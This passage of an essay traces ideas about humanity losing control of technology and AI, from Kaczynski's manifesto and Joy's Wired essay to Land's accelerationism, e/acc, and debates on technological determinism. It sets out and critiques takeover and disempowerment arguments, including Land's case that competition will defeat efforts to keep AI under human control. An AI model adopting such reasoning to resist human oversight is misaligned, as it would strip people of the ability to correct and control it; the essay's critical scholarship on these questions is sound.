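People who wanted to get out of a trap would behave this way, taking the easy step alone and asking for the harder ones to bind everybody. A company that expected a common limit to preserve its lead could make the same proposal, so we can't infer the motive from the essay alone. Altman's promise to match is better evidence. If companies want to cooperate as long as others do, they are closer to Rousseau's stag hunters than to players in a prisoner's dilemma.

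On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Donald Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The six companies reached an agreement, as one would expect from the argument about small groups. But the accord is voluntary and has no limit on the pace of development and no penalty like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, so a company can sign it and keep racing.

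The auditors might still change what companies know about each other. In the race model, learning that a rival is close behind can make a leader less careful. Learning how careful the rival is would be more useful, because each company could then see whether the others were keeping a promise to match its precautions.

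## The Unabomber manifesto and Bill Joy's essay of 2000

In one case, written evidence shows how the older critique reached people writing about AI. Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs, took much of his view of technology from Ellul. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted part of Kaczynski's manifesto in a book, where the computer scientist Bill Joy read it. Joy quoted it in a magazine essay about the dangers of new technology, and the essay was widely debated in public.

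### Kaczynski and the bombings

Kaczynski (1942–2023) taught mathematics at Berkeley for two years, resigned in 1969 and later moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs. They killed Hugh Scrutton, who ran a computer shop, Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, and Gilbert Murray, who headed a forestry trade association. They also injured 23 people, according to the political theorist Sean Fleming's *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024). The injured included the computer scientist David Gelernter, whose right hand and eye never fully recovered.

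In 1995 Kaczynski threatened to kill again unless a newspaper published his manifesto. The Washington Post printed it on 19 September, on the advice of the Attorney General and the director of the FBI, who hoped a reader would recognise the author. His brother did, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski the following April. He received eight consecutive life sentences without parole (al-Gharbi, 2023) and killed himself in prison in June 2023.

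Kaczynski probably believed what he published. His lawyers argued, against his wishes, that he was mentally ill, and a psychiatrist for the defence provisionally diagnosed schizophrenia. The prosecutors argued that he was sane and that his politics were a cover for hatred, quoting a 1971 journal entry in which he gave his motive as "simply personal revenge". Fleming, who read the journals and letters, found little sign of delusions. He also pointed out that in the same entry Kaczynski directed his revenge at the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment, so the motive was both personal and political.

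### The argument of the manifesto

In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), Kaczynski called for a revolution to destroy industrial technology everywhere, and spent much of the text arguing that reform would fail. He signed it "FC", for Freedom Club, and wrote as "we", although he worked alone.

Kaczynski started from the claim that people never choose the form of their society. He argued that small reforms fade because the long-term trend reasserts itself, and that large ones change everything else in ways nobody can foresee. He conceded that the point about small reforms is "almost a tautology", since he wouldn't call a trend long-term if a small change could redirect it. The point therefore can't show that the growth of technology is such a trend. He dismissed the American Revolution, an obvious counterexample, by saying that it only pushed politics further in the direction it was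 already going.

The car is much better evidence. At first nobody had to own one, and people who walked lost nothing. Then cities spread out until most people lived too far from work and shops to walk, and drivers had to take on licences, insurance and monthly payments. Kaczynski expected the same to happen with methods of changing behaviour. He thought that if most parents put their children through a programme that makes them keen to study, a parent who refuses will raise a child whom nobody wants to employ. He was describing a multipolar trap, 19 years before Alexander's essay.

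Kaczynski also held that "the system", by which he meant industrial society and its technology, meets human needs only where this helps it to function. It feeds people, for example, because it would stop working if they starved. He thought this dependence had so far limited how badly a society could treat its members, since people pushed too far rebelled, fell ill or avoided work. He expected drugs, propaganda and eventually genetic engineering to remove the limit by changing people until they could bear conditions they would otherwise resist. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same protection but expect people to lose it when institutions no longer need their work.

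### The three paragraphs on intelligent machines

Kaczynski turned to machines that can do everything better than people only late in the manifesto. He described one possibility in which people keep control of the machines and another in which they do not.

If people let machines make decisions, the machines can gain power without seizing it and without anyone knowingly surrendering it. People hand over one decision after another because the machines make better ones. Eventually society becomes too complex for people to make the necessary decisions intelligently, and they depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

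According to the manifesto, if people keep control of the machines, a tiny elite will hold it and everyone else will be superfluous. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out. A kind elite would provide food, hobbies and treatment for anyone dissatisfied. Most people would then be happy but not free, with "the status of domestic animals". Butler had imagined much the same fate in 1863.

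The account of machines in control is a very short version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, without its explanation of wages, taxes and culture. The account of the elite, also incomplete, anticipates Drago and Laine. People can depend completely on a machine and still control it. A modern city couldn't survive for long without electricity, yet governments still decide who runs the power stations and what they may charge. Kaczynski's argument therefore depends on his claim that people could no longer judge the machines' decisions. He gave no reason why they couldn't have one machine explain or check another's work, and whether they could is still one of the main disagreements about AI.

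### What Kaczynski took from Ellul and others

Kaczynski left a set of notes on his sources out of the published version, so newspaper readers couldn't easily tell how much he owed to Ellul. Fleming used these notes and the papers Kaczynski left to the University of Michigan. He concluded that the critique of technology comes mainly from Ellul, while other ideas come from popular science:

- The "power process", a supposed human need to reach goals that take real effort, comes from the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman.
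- "Surrogate activities", such as sport, hobbies and research, which people take up because staying alive no longer takes much effort, come from the same two writers.
- "Oversocialisation", meaning that people have absorbed society's rules so deeply that they suffer for it, probably comes from the biologist René Dubos.
- "Wild nature" comes from the environmental historian Roderick Nash.

According to Cyborgology's *The Unabomber's Favorite Philosopher (and Mine)* (2012), Kaczynski's brother said that Kaczynski considered Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society* his "bible". Kaczynski claimed that he had already worked out about half of it himself, which nobody can check. He also exchanged letters with Ellul, as Stephen Hayward notes in Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023).

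Ellul's influence is clearest in the claim that technology forms a single whole, whose good parts can't be kept without the bad. Kaczynski's example is medicine, which needs advances in chemistry, physics and computing, as well as a society rich enough to pay for the equipment. He also shares Ellul's claim that technology never retreats unless the whole civilisation breaks down. Kaczynski added the call for destruction himself, and Hayward observes that Ellul never became an anti-technology radical.

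Fleming also found large gaps in Kaczynski's reading. Kaczynski called himself an anarchist but didn't know the main anarchist writers, and of Ellul's books he had read only those on technology, propaganda and revolution. He had heard of Heidegger and detested him. Commentators noticed echoes of Mumford, but Kaczynski read Mumford only after sending the manifesto to the newspapers. Without the archive, a historian could easily have listed Mumford as a source because of the resemblance.

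### From Kurzweil to Joy

Kurzweil reprinted the three paragraphs in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a book that looks forward to people merging with machines. Readers learned who had written them only when they turned the page. Kurzweil accepted that industry had done real damage, but thought there were too many people, and too little nature left, for anyone to go back to life before industry.

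Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference in the autumn of 1998 and read the passage in an early copy of the book. He quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in the April issue of Wired. Joy was a friend of Gelernter and felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning. He began showing it to friends and watching their reactions when they learned who had written it. *Technological Slavery*, a later collection of Kaczynski's writings, reprints Joy's remark about the passage in its opening pages, where it looks like an endorsement, though Joy never gave one.

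Joy was right to consider the passage separately. Whether people could drift into dependence on machines has nothing to do with who described it, and the three paragraphs rely on hardly any of the premises Kaczynski used to justify violence. To justify it, he also had to claim that reform could never work and that an early collapse would do less harm than a late one, although he expected many people to die in it. In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2018), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen finds that the theory depends on "highly implausible philosophical premises" and should be rejected as a whole, though he thinks some of Kaczynski's worries deserve attention.

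Kaczynski's case for violence also fails on his own principles. He held that nobody can predict the results of a large social change, yet he was confident that the survivors of a collapse would live close to nature and mostly govern themselves. He also held that technical necessity guides the system whatever its members believe, in which case killing the owner of a computer shop could not weaken it.

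He wrote in the manifesto that FC had to kill people to get its message before the public. The murders did get the text printed, but al-Gharbi notes that few people read all of it and that no revolution followed. However, the online magazine UnHerd quotes Fleming on a Mexican group inspired by Kaczynski that began sending bombs to scientists in 2011.

### Joy's own argument

Most of Joy's essay is about a different worry, that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) and robotics might one day copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ or a tiny self-copying machine could multiply after its maker had lost control of it. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and huge factories, whereas these technologies might require little more than knowledge and a small laboratory.

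Joy feared that technology would give extreme individuals far too much power, which is nearly the opposite of Kaczynski's complaint that large organisations had taken power from individuals and left them with far less than their ancestors had. Kaczynski's own record helps to explain Joy's fear. He killed three people in 17 years of working alone, but someone equally determined might kill millions with a weapon that spread by itself.

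Joy came closer to the recent argument when he quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec expected robot industries to compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. He based this prediction on how markets work and on how species die out when they meet stronger competitors, and his reasoning has very little to do with Ellul's.

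Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had abandoned biological weapons on its own in 1969 and that an international ban followed in 1972. He recognised that any such agreement would need inspections, and hoped that scientists would refuse to do forbidden work.

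Joy's precedent, the ban on biological weapons, is weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Germ weapons also have almost no commercial use, while the technologies Joy worried about could lead to medicines and better machines for anyone who kept working on them. Kurzweil made a similar argument in reply, and supported only narrow bans, for example on machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

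Some of the danger has also receded. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that self-copying machines might consume the living world, but in 2004 he explained that molecular factories would not need such machines.

### The reply from Brown and Duguid

The best-known reply to Joy came within weeks from John Seely Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse, and neither happened. They argued that Joy had made the same mistake by considering the technology without the society around it. Governments, courts, campaigners and customers respond to a technology while engineers are still developing it, and their responses change what it becomes. Their main example was genetically modified food, which had seemed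 unstoppable until protests forced companies to retreat.

Farmers in the European Union grow almost none of these crops, but American farmers plant modified varieties on over 90 per cent of their maize and soya land. Protest limited where the technology was used but did not stop it. Human genetic engineering supports Brown and Duguid better. Kaczynski predicted that any barrier against it would break down, "probably sooner" than later. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, a court sent him to prison, and most countries still forbid the practice.

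The reply works well against Joy, because the dangers he describes are frightening enough for people to organise against them. Kaczynski had tried to answer it in advance by arguing that control over people would arrive through many small steps, each of which looks beneficial, so effective resistance would never form. European shoppers rejected genetically modified food although nobody could point to a disaster, which weakens his argument. But they succeeded because supermarkets needed their money. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI could end this kind of dependence, the social response would lose its force just when people most needed it.

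### Competing systems

The manifesto doesn't clearly explain why technology keeps growing. Kaczynski mentioned competition, writing that small businesses often have to adopt a new technology to survive and that rivalry between nations promotes technology, but he gave more weight to people's dependence on technology and to scientists' enjoyment of their work. In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, which he published from prison in 2016, he made natural selection his central explanation.

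The book is about "self-propagating systems", meaning anything that tends to preserve and spread itself, such as an animal, a company, a criminal gang or a state. His argument runs as follows:

1. Wherever resources are plentiful, such systems arise, and natural selection makes them better at surviving and spreading.
2. In the short term, selection favours systems that pursue immediate advantage and ignore long-term effects.
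3. The parts of a larger system come to depend on it and on the conditions inside it.
4. Transport and communication limit how far a system can reach, and today they reach round the world.
5. Power therefore collects in a small number of global systems, which compete until they have destroyed the conditions for complex life.

He illustrated the second step with small rival kingdoms in a forest. A kingdom that clears more trees can grow more food and raise a bigger army, so it conquers neighbours that spare their trees, even if the clearing eventually ruins the soil. In the past, other regions survived such a collapse, but a worldwide system would leave no region outside it.

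Whether the careful kingdom loses depends on timing. Suppose cleared land fails after 50 years. If the neighbours attack after 10, the careful kingdom disappears and Kaczynski is right. If they wait 60, the careful kingdom is the only one that can still feed an army. His conclusion requires that rivals nearly always win before the damage weakens them.

The last step also conflicts with Olson's theory, under which a few large parties should restrain themselves more easily than many small ones. The nuclear powers did cut the world's warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Kaczynski could reply that rulers keep such agreements only while it suits them. The last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026, though the stockpiles are still far smaller than they were.

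Kaczynski's example of the kingdoms has the same structure as Alexander's example of the rats, which gave up art to find more food. Kaczynski was in a high-security prison when Alexander's essay appeared online, so he had probably never seen it, and Darwin's theory is enough to explain the similarity. Hendrycks later applied natural selection to AI systems, but he thought that people could weaken it. Kaczynski ruled out any such control, so he could recommend only that revolutionaries bring down the whole system.

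Kaczynski also addressed people who hoped technology would make them immortal. He argued that competing systems look after people only while they are useful, because a system that spent resources on useless people would lose to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same claim about firms and states. Neither text explains why a very rich system could not afford the small cost of keeping people comfortable. Rich countries spend a great deal on pets and pensioners, though neither group contributes much to the strength of the state.

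### What later writers took

Joy's proposal reached other writers on catastrophic risk. The British astronomer Martin Rees discussed it in *Our Final Century* (2003), and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to the dangers of Joy's three technologies. Both writers were mainly concerned with accidents, terrorists and whether to give up research, and they gave much less attention to the slow drift into dependence that had first troubled Joy.

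Writers on AI risk also had sources older than the manifesto. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that could design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993, two years before the Post printed the manifesto, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made the argument from competition. He wrote that automation gives such a competitive advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

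The later writers also cite other sources, such as Bostrom in Alexander's case and Tilly in that of Kulveit and colleagues, which makes independent rediscovery likely. Influence is still possible, because thousands of programmers read Joy's essay in 2000, and someone can remember an idea for years after forgetting where it came from, or prefer not to name a murderer as its source. A letter or interview in which one of the later writers traced the idea to Joy would be much better evidence than similar wording such as "drift", which Winner was already using in 1977.

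Even proof of that kind would not show that the recent argument derives from Ellul's. Kurzweil reprinted only the manifesto's paragraphs on intelligent machines, and Ellul had ridiculed the idea that machines could think or replace people altogether. Kurzweil left out the chapters that owe the most to Ellul, on why technologies cannot be separated and how people are made to adapt.

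## Accelerationism

Kaczynski and the English philosopher Nick Land both thought nobody could steer the technological system, but Kaczynski wanted to destroy it, while Land welcomed it. Land is the best-known accelerationist, although people now use the word for several groups that share little beyond wanting technology to develop faster. The critic Benjamin Noys gave accelerationism its name in 2010 and meant it as a criticism, as Cunningham notes in *A Marxist Heresy*.

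### A suggestion from 1972

The idea goes back to *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. According to C4SS's *Deleuze, Guattari and Market* (2017), they wrote after the revolts of the 1960s had failed to overthrow capitalism. The economist Samir Amin was advising poor countries to withdraw from the world market, but Deleuze and Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should instead go further with the market and "accelerate the process".

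Deleuze and Guattari reasoned that markets dissolve old ties, a process they called deterritorialisation. A peasant who moves to a city for wages leaves behind his landlord, his priest and the customs of his village. Capitalism then ties him down again, for example to a factory and a mortgage. They suggested that the dissolving had perhaps not gone far enough. They also held that nothing has ever died of its own contradictions. *Deleuze and Guattari*, an online essay about the pair, picks out this claim as important for Land. If Deleuze and Guattari were right, Marxists who waited for capitalism to collapse under its own crises would wait forever. But the claim also casts doubt on their earlier suggestion, because speeding up the market might only produce faster capitalism.

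The passage consists mostly of questions and offers no programme. Its key phrase comes from Friedrich Nietzsche, a source that commentators have neglected, according to Synthetic Zero's *Nietzsche's accelerationist fragment in Deleuze & Guattari's Anti-Oedipus* (2015). Nietzsche wrote in a notebook about the levelling of Europeans into a uniform mass, not about the market. He wanted to hasten this levelling so that a stronger kind of person could stand apart from the mass.

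### Land's account of capital

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. In "Machinic Desire" (1993) he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from its enemy's resources. The enemy is humanity, which supplies the labour, money and inventions. The phrase "from the future" makes sense without time travel if one describes a process by its end, as when someone says that a caterpillar is building a butterfly.

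He gave the talk "Meltdown" the following year, according to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). It mixes philosophy with science fiction and slang, but its economic reasoning is fairly simple. Employers count wages as a cost, so they buy machines to replace workers. The profits pay for better machines, and the market finances machine intelligence even though no buyer set out to create it. Land called man "a problem, drag" for capital to overcome. Owners gain from the process only while they follow the rule of maximum profit, so they don't control it either. Land thought the process had escaped their control in the late nineteenth century and that fascism was one of the panicked attempts to regain it.

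In the same talk, Land listed thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, so the series converges on 2012. His most quoted sentence comes soon after the list: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." If readers take the dates as fiction, the dates are not evidence that history is speeding up. World economic growth, one ordinary measure, slowed from about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s.

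"Teleoplexy" (2014) states the theory more soberly. It argues that people first used tools and markets as means to a better life, but that profit and growth have become the economy's goals, and human wants have become means to them. This is close to Winner's reverse adaptation, except that Land doesn't regret it. He also argued that prices let the economy measure itself and use the result to improve itself. A stock market, for example, constantly estimates what every company is worth, and investors move money to those they expect to grow. Non's *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* accordingly describes Land's capitalism as a "self-modeling" system.

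Land writes about capital as though it had plans. Heystee rewrote Ellul's sentences so that people perform the actions, and most of Land's claims still hold when rewritten the same way. For example, investors put money where they expect the highest return. But the rewritten claims no longer imply that this must lead to machine intelligence, because investors will buy housing or cigarette companies if those pay better. Land's forecast therefore depends on AI remaining a better investment than the alternatives.

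By 2017 Land was stressing speed, arguing in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that any deliberate response would now take too long, so events "increasingly just happen". Wiener had earlier had the same worry but concluded, more practically, that people should decide a machine's purpose before they start it.

### Why Land thought resistance was futile

Land's case for taking capital's side becomes clearest in his later blog posts on artificial intelligence. It has five steps:

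1. Whatever an intelligent system aims at, it will do better if it survives, gathers resources and becomes more intelligent. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro called such aims "basic drives".
2. Nature has never produced any other kind of final aim. Whatever people value for its own sake began as something that helped their ancestors survive.
3. A system that seeks greater intelligence for its own sake will outgrow one that also serves an outside purpose, such as human welfare.
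4. Competition will therefore eliminate systems that serve outside purposes, and attempts to restrict intelligence to human aims will fail.
5. Ruthless selection produced everything of value, so sheltering anyone from it leads to decline.

Land attacked what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On that view, a brilliant chess program may seek more computing power, but only to win at chess. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack explains the disagreement through capitalism. People who accept the thesis think that pursuing resources for their own sake mistakes a means for an end, while Land denies that there is any higher end.

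The second step doesn't support this denial. Parental love probably evolved because it helped people pass on their genes, yet parents love adopted children, and couples who love each other use contraception. An aim that began as a means can become an end and then work against its original function. This suggests that selection can produce many kinds of final aims, as Bostrom's thesis allows.

Land also imagined Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thought Gandhi should take it, because nobody has a better guide to what is right than intelligence. But Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or think harder about his values first. The example also assumes that greater intelligence improves a person's values, which is the point in dispute. If it doesn't, the pill may make Gandhi willing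 to kill and better able to do it.

The third step depends on how much growth an economy loses by serving the outside purpose. Suppose one automated economy reinvests all its gains and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends 1 per cent of its gains on keeping people well and grows by 9.9 per cent. After a century the second economy is still 91 per cent as large as the first. That is probably enough to survive, unless a small lead allows the first to conquer the second. Weakening the competition, as Hendrycks proposed, would make conquest less likely.

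Land's own account of politics also counts against the fourth step. He wanted to disable the authorities that try to keep intelligence under control, which he called the "Human Security System". If these authorities can delay the process, resisting it has some effect.

### Alexander's answer

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander gave Land more credit than most critics do, because he too expected competition to strip away human values. Land coined "Gnon", a reversed acronym of "Nature or Nature's God", for the reality that punishes societies when they ignore its laws. Alexander identified Gnon with Moloch and asked why anyone should be loyal to it.

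His example is a wasp that paralyses a caterpillar and lays eggs inside it, so that the young eat the caterpillar alive. Evolution favours this behaviour, but people can still object to it. Alexander applied the same reasoning to societies. Even if confining women to motherhood made a country stronger, its citizens could still decide that the added strength did not justify it.

He added that obedience would not even keep people safe, because any benefits they have received from selection are accidents of a blind process that may discard them at the next step. Alexander therefore considered surrender as hopeless as Land considered resistance, and his alternative to both was the superintelligent gardener.

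A more general objection is that surviving does not make something valuable. Smallpox survived for thousands of years, and nobody thinks it was wrong to eradicate it. Land could reply that human judgement is itself a product of selection, so nobody can stand outside the process and condemn it, but then nobody can approve of it either. The fifth step would then have no moral force. It would be another prediction, and a doubtful one if Alexander is right that people make art and philosophy mainly when competition slackens.

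The objection doesn't refute Land's forecast, since someone may agree that the winners would deserve no loyalty and still expect them to win. Bostrom showed, however, that even an admirer of superintelligence could spare humanity by giving up very little, keeping our galaxy for people and letting superintelligence have the rest of the universe. Alexander responded pessimistically that unrestrained competition would not leave people even our galaxy.

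### Acceleration under collective control

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, two left-wing theorists then based in Britain, tried to separate acceleration from the market in their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, published on the website Critical Legal Thinking in 2013. They accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They argued that capitalism moves quickly but only towards profit, and so produces patent wars and slightly better gadgets. They also recalled that the economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work about three hours a day, which had not happened despite advances in technology.

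Williams and Srnicek wanted a post-capitalist society to take over existing factories, networks and software and put them to common use. They defined democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", and wanted to avoid both a totalitarian centre and "a capricious emergent order beyond our control". They agreed with Land that nobody directs capitalism, but thought that a better-organised left could change this. Marcuse had also believed that the techniques of an oppressive economy could serve freedom.

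Their chief example was Project Cybersyn, in which Chile's socialist government linked state-owned factories to a central control room by telex in the early 1970s. They blamed its failure on the political and technical limits of the time. A military coup ended the project in 1973, so it can't show whether such planning would have worked, though it does show that planners need to keep control of the state.

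Competition between countries is a harder problem for the manifesto. A planned economy that shortened the working day would still have rivals, and the manifesto offers no way to keep them from overtaking that economy. It also gives secrecy and hierarchy a place in effective politics, which makes it less clear who would exercise the collective mastery.

### Effective accelerationism

According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc", began in May 2022 with a tweet from an account called Beff Jezos. The account belonged to the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The investor Joe Lonsdale describes the movement as countering people who sow distrust of technology.

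That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) derived their politics from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argued that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and copy themselves, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successively better at this. They considered central control "practically impossible" because regulators rely on models too simple for such a complicated system. They concluded that people should leave technology to competition and follow the "will of the universe".

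The notes clearly draw on Land. A footnote credits him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and the notes look forward to a "technocapital singularity", a phrase from the first sentence of his "Meltdown".

The physics cited in the notes doesn't support their politics. The second law of thermodynamics holds that the total entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system doesn't decrease. It doesn't imply that the fastest route to disorder is desirable. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat far faster than a living forest does, but that isn't a reason to start one. The notes also cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster in more varied populations. But fitness there means reproductive success, so the theorem can't show that the successful variants are good for anyone. One reader commented under the notes with a story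 about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil.

Verdon and bayeslord also promised that conscious minds would outcompete unconscious machines. Bostrom had feared the opposite. In the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one contributor asked both sides for evidence. Without their promise, Verdon and bayeslord would be welcoming the same future without consciousness that Land does.

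### Andreessen's denial

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He listed Land and Beff Jezos among his "patron saints". He took the idea of a techno-capital machine from Land, but he reversed its meaning by insisting that the machine "works for us". He called preventable deaths that result from slowing AI "a form of murder".

Andreessen had an economic argument for this confidence. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions created, while most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Andreessen concluded that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic" (quoted in Mother Jones). He also argued that human wants are endless, so there will always be more work for people and machines to do.

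Nordhaus's data cover 1948 to 2001, when most consumers earned wages, and lower prices help only people with money to spend. Endless wants don't guarantee work for people either, because an employer can meet a new want with a machine. Andreessen's denial that people will lose control therefore assumes that markets will still need people, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

| | Will people lose control? | Attitude |
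|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes, and the process has long been under way | Approves |
| Williams and Srnicek | Capitalism already escapes control, but people could master it | Want faster technology under collective control |
| Beff Jezos and bayeslord | Central control is practically impossible, and intelligence will move beyond biology | Approve, and expect consciousness to survive |
| Andreessen | No, the machine serves people | Wants faster growth through markets |

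### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The left's quarrel with Land continued in 2025, when the philosopher Reza Negarestani attacked him in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*. Negarestani, whose essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" belongs to the rationalist side of accelerationism, argued that politeness towards a position that is immune to reasons becomes a form of complicity. The charge fits the fourth and fifth steps of Land's argument especially well, because Land can dismiss any human objection as another attempt to hold intelligence back.

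Lê (2026), an admirer of Land, complains in *The no-human future* that terrorists and technology entrepreneurs both treat accelerationism as a weapon, whereas Land had seen something much darker. The terrorists are mainly far-right extremists who use the word for attacks meant to hasten society's collapse, a strategy closer to Kaczynski's than to Land's. The complaint about entrepreneurs is fair as a reading of Land's texts, which describe a process that has already escaped human control and so cannot be wielded by anyone. But Land is partly responsible for the political confusion, because in the 2010s he wrote against democracy and became an important figure for the far right.

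An article in Spike Art Magazine argues that Land's scenario has in some sense already arrived, as a gradual erosion of human intellect and worker protections rather than a sudden singularity. This reading brings Land close to the literature on gradual disempowerment. Land's approval is not evidence for the claim, which would need the same measurements of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

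In August 2025 Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its backers evidently believe elected politicians can still slow the technology down.

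## Technological determinism and the objection from social studies of technology

Historians and sociologists have argued since the 1960s about whether people can steer technology as a whole. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a largely fixed path and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics long accused Ellul of holding this view, and some now make the same charge against work on gradual disempowerment. The most developed objection comes from science and technology studies, whose researchers examine how engineers, firms and users decide what form a machine will take.

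### What a determinist claims

The American economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate version of technological determinism in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill produces one with an industrial capitalist. Heilbroner asked whether inventions come in a fixed order, and whether a given set of machines requires a particular kind of society.

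As evidence of a fixed order, he pointed out that several people often make the same invention at about the same time, that inventors rarely leap far beyond existing knowledge, and that experts can often predict roughly what will come next. He attributed the order to what each invention requires. In the first century AD, for example, Hero of Alexandria described a small ball spun by steam, but James Watt's engine needed a cylinder that fitted its piston closely, and nobody could bore one accurately enough until the 1770s.

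Heilbroner thought machines also shape society, because a steam-mill needs workers with certain skills who keep regular hours under supervision. But society decides how much to spend on invention, and a labour-saving machine will hardly spread where labour is cheap. He therefore called his position soft determinism. He also limited it to one period of history, when capitalism had freed technical change before there were institutions able to guide it.

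A hard determinist holds that technology drives history and that people can at most delay it. A soft determinist sees technology as one strong cause among several, working through markets, laws and habits. Only the soft determinist has reason to ask which institutions might guide technology better.

In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three claims that writers called "technological determinism". The normative claim is that people let efficiency replace moral and political judgement, so technology seems to run by itself. The nomological claim is that the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future, whatever people want. The unintended consequences claim is that technology has effects that nobody foresaw and so nobody controls. Bimber thought only the nomological claim deserved the name, because people's values can change and an unforeseen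 result isn't necessarily inevitable.

By Bimber's standard, few of the older critics were determinists. Ellul's argument about efficiency is normative, and Winner's drift is a case of unintended consequences. Kulveit and colleagues don't fit any of the three senses, since they rely mainly on competition, which can push people towards a result they foresee and dislike. Falling outside Bimber's strict definition doesn't make these writers' conclusions less worrying, because a process can be very hard to stop even if no law of nature makes it inevitable.

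### How the bicycle got its shape

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the rival view in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). They argued that people want different things from a machine and so disagree about whether it works. In their view, a researcher has to explain how that disagreement ended, rather than say, as historians often do, that the successful design worked better than the others.

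Their main example was the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, whose pedals were fixed to the front wheel. Each turn of the pedals carried the rider about 4.7 metres with a wheel 1.5 metres across, but only 2.2 metres with a 70-centimetre wheel, so larger wheels were faster. A large wheel also meant that a rider who hit a stone could fall head first over the handlebars.

Pinch and Bijker first identified the relevant social groups, each made up of people who gave the bicycle the same meaning. Athletic young men liked the danger because it let them show off. Older men and many women considered it unsafe, and it was almost impossible to ride in a long skirt. Pinch and Bijker called these rival meanings interpretive flexibility. Each group saw its own problems, and each problem had several possible solutions. A woman who couldn't ride in a skirt might use a tricycle or a lower bicycle, or wear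 something else. So makers tried many designs at once. They moved the saddle back, shrank the front wheel, or drove the rear wheel with a chain, so that a small wheel could turn faster than the pedals.

The variety ended through what Pinch and Bijker called closure, when the relevant groups came to regard a problem as solved. Sometimes advertising was enough, as when the makers of the Facile, a somewhat lower high-wheeler, announced that it was almost perfectly safe. At other times a design spread because people found a new problem for it to solve. John Dunlop patented his air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and laughed at how the tyre looked, but they adopted it for its speed after riders using it began to win races. By about 1898 "bicycle" meant a machine with two low wheels of equal size, a chain driving the rear one and air-filled tyres.

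The story shows that nobody in 1870 could have predicted the modern bicycle from the laws of physics. But the air tyre won over the racers because it was faster, and no argument would have made a slower tyre win. Pinch and Bijker could answer that speed counted only because people cared about races, and later events support them. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the one-hour record on a recumbent bicycle, which he rode lying back. The following year the international cycling union ruled that such machines could not compete. Recumbents remain faster on the flat, but very few people ride them.

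### Momentum, and people with no say

The American historian Thomas Hughes tried to combine the two views. In *Networks of Power* (1983) he compared electricity supply in Berlin, Chicago and London between 1880 and 1930. Engineers in all three cities knew much the same science. In Chicago one company bought up its rivals and built huge power stations. London's local authorities guarded their independence, and just before the First World War the city had 65 electricity suppliers working at ten frequencies. Politics therefore had a strong influence in the systems' early years.

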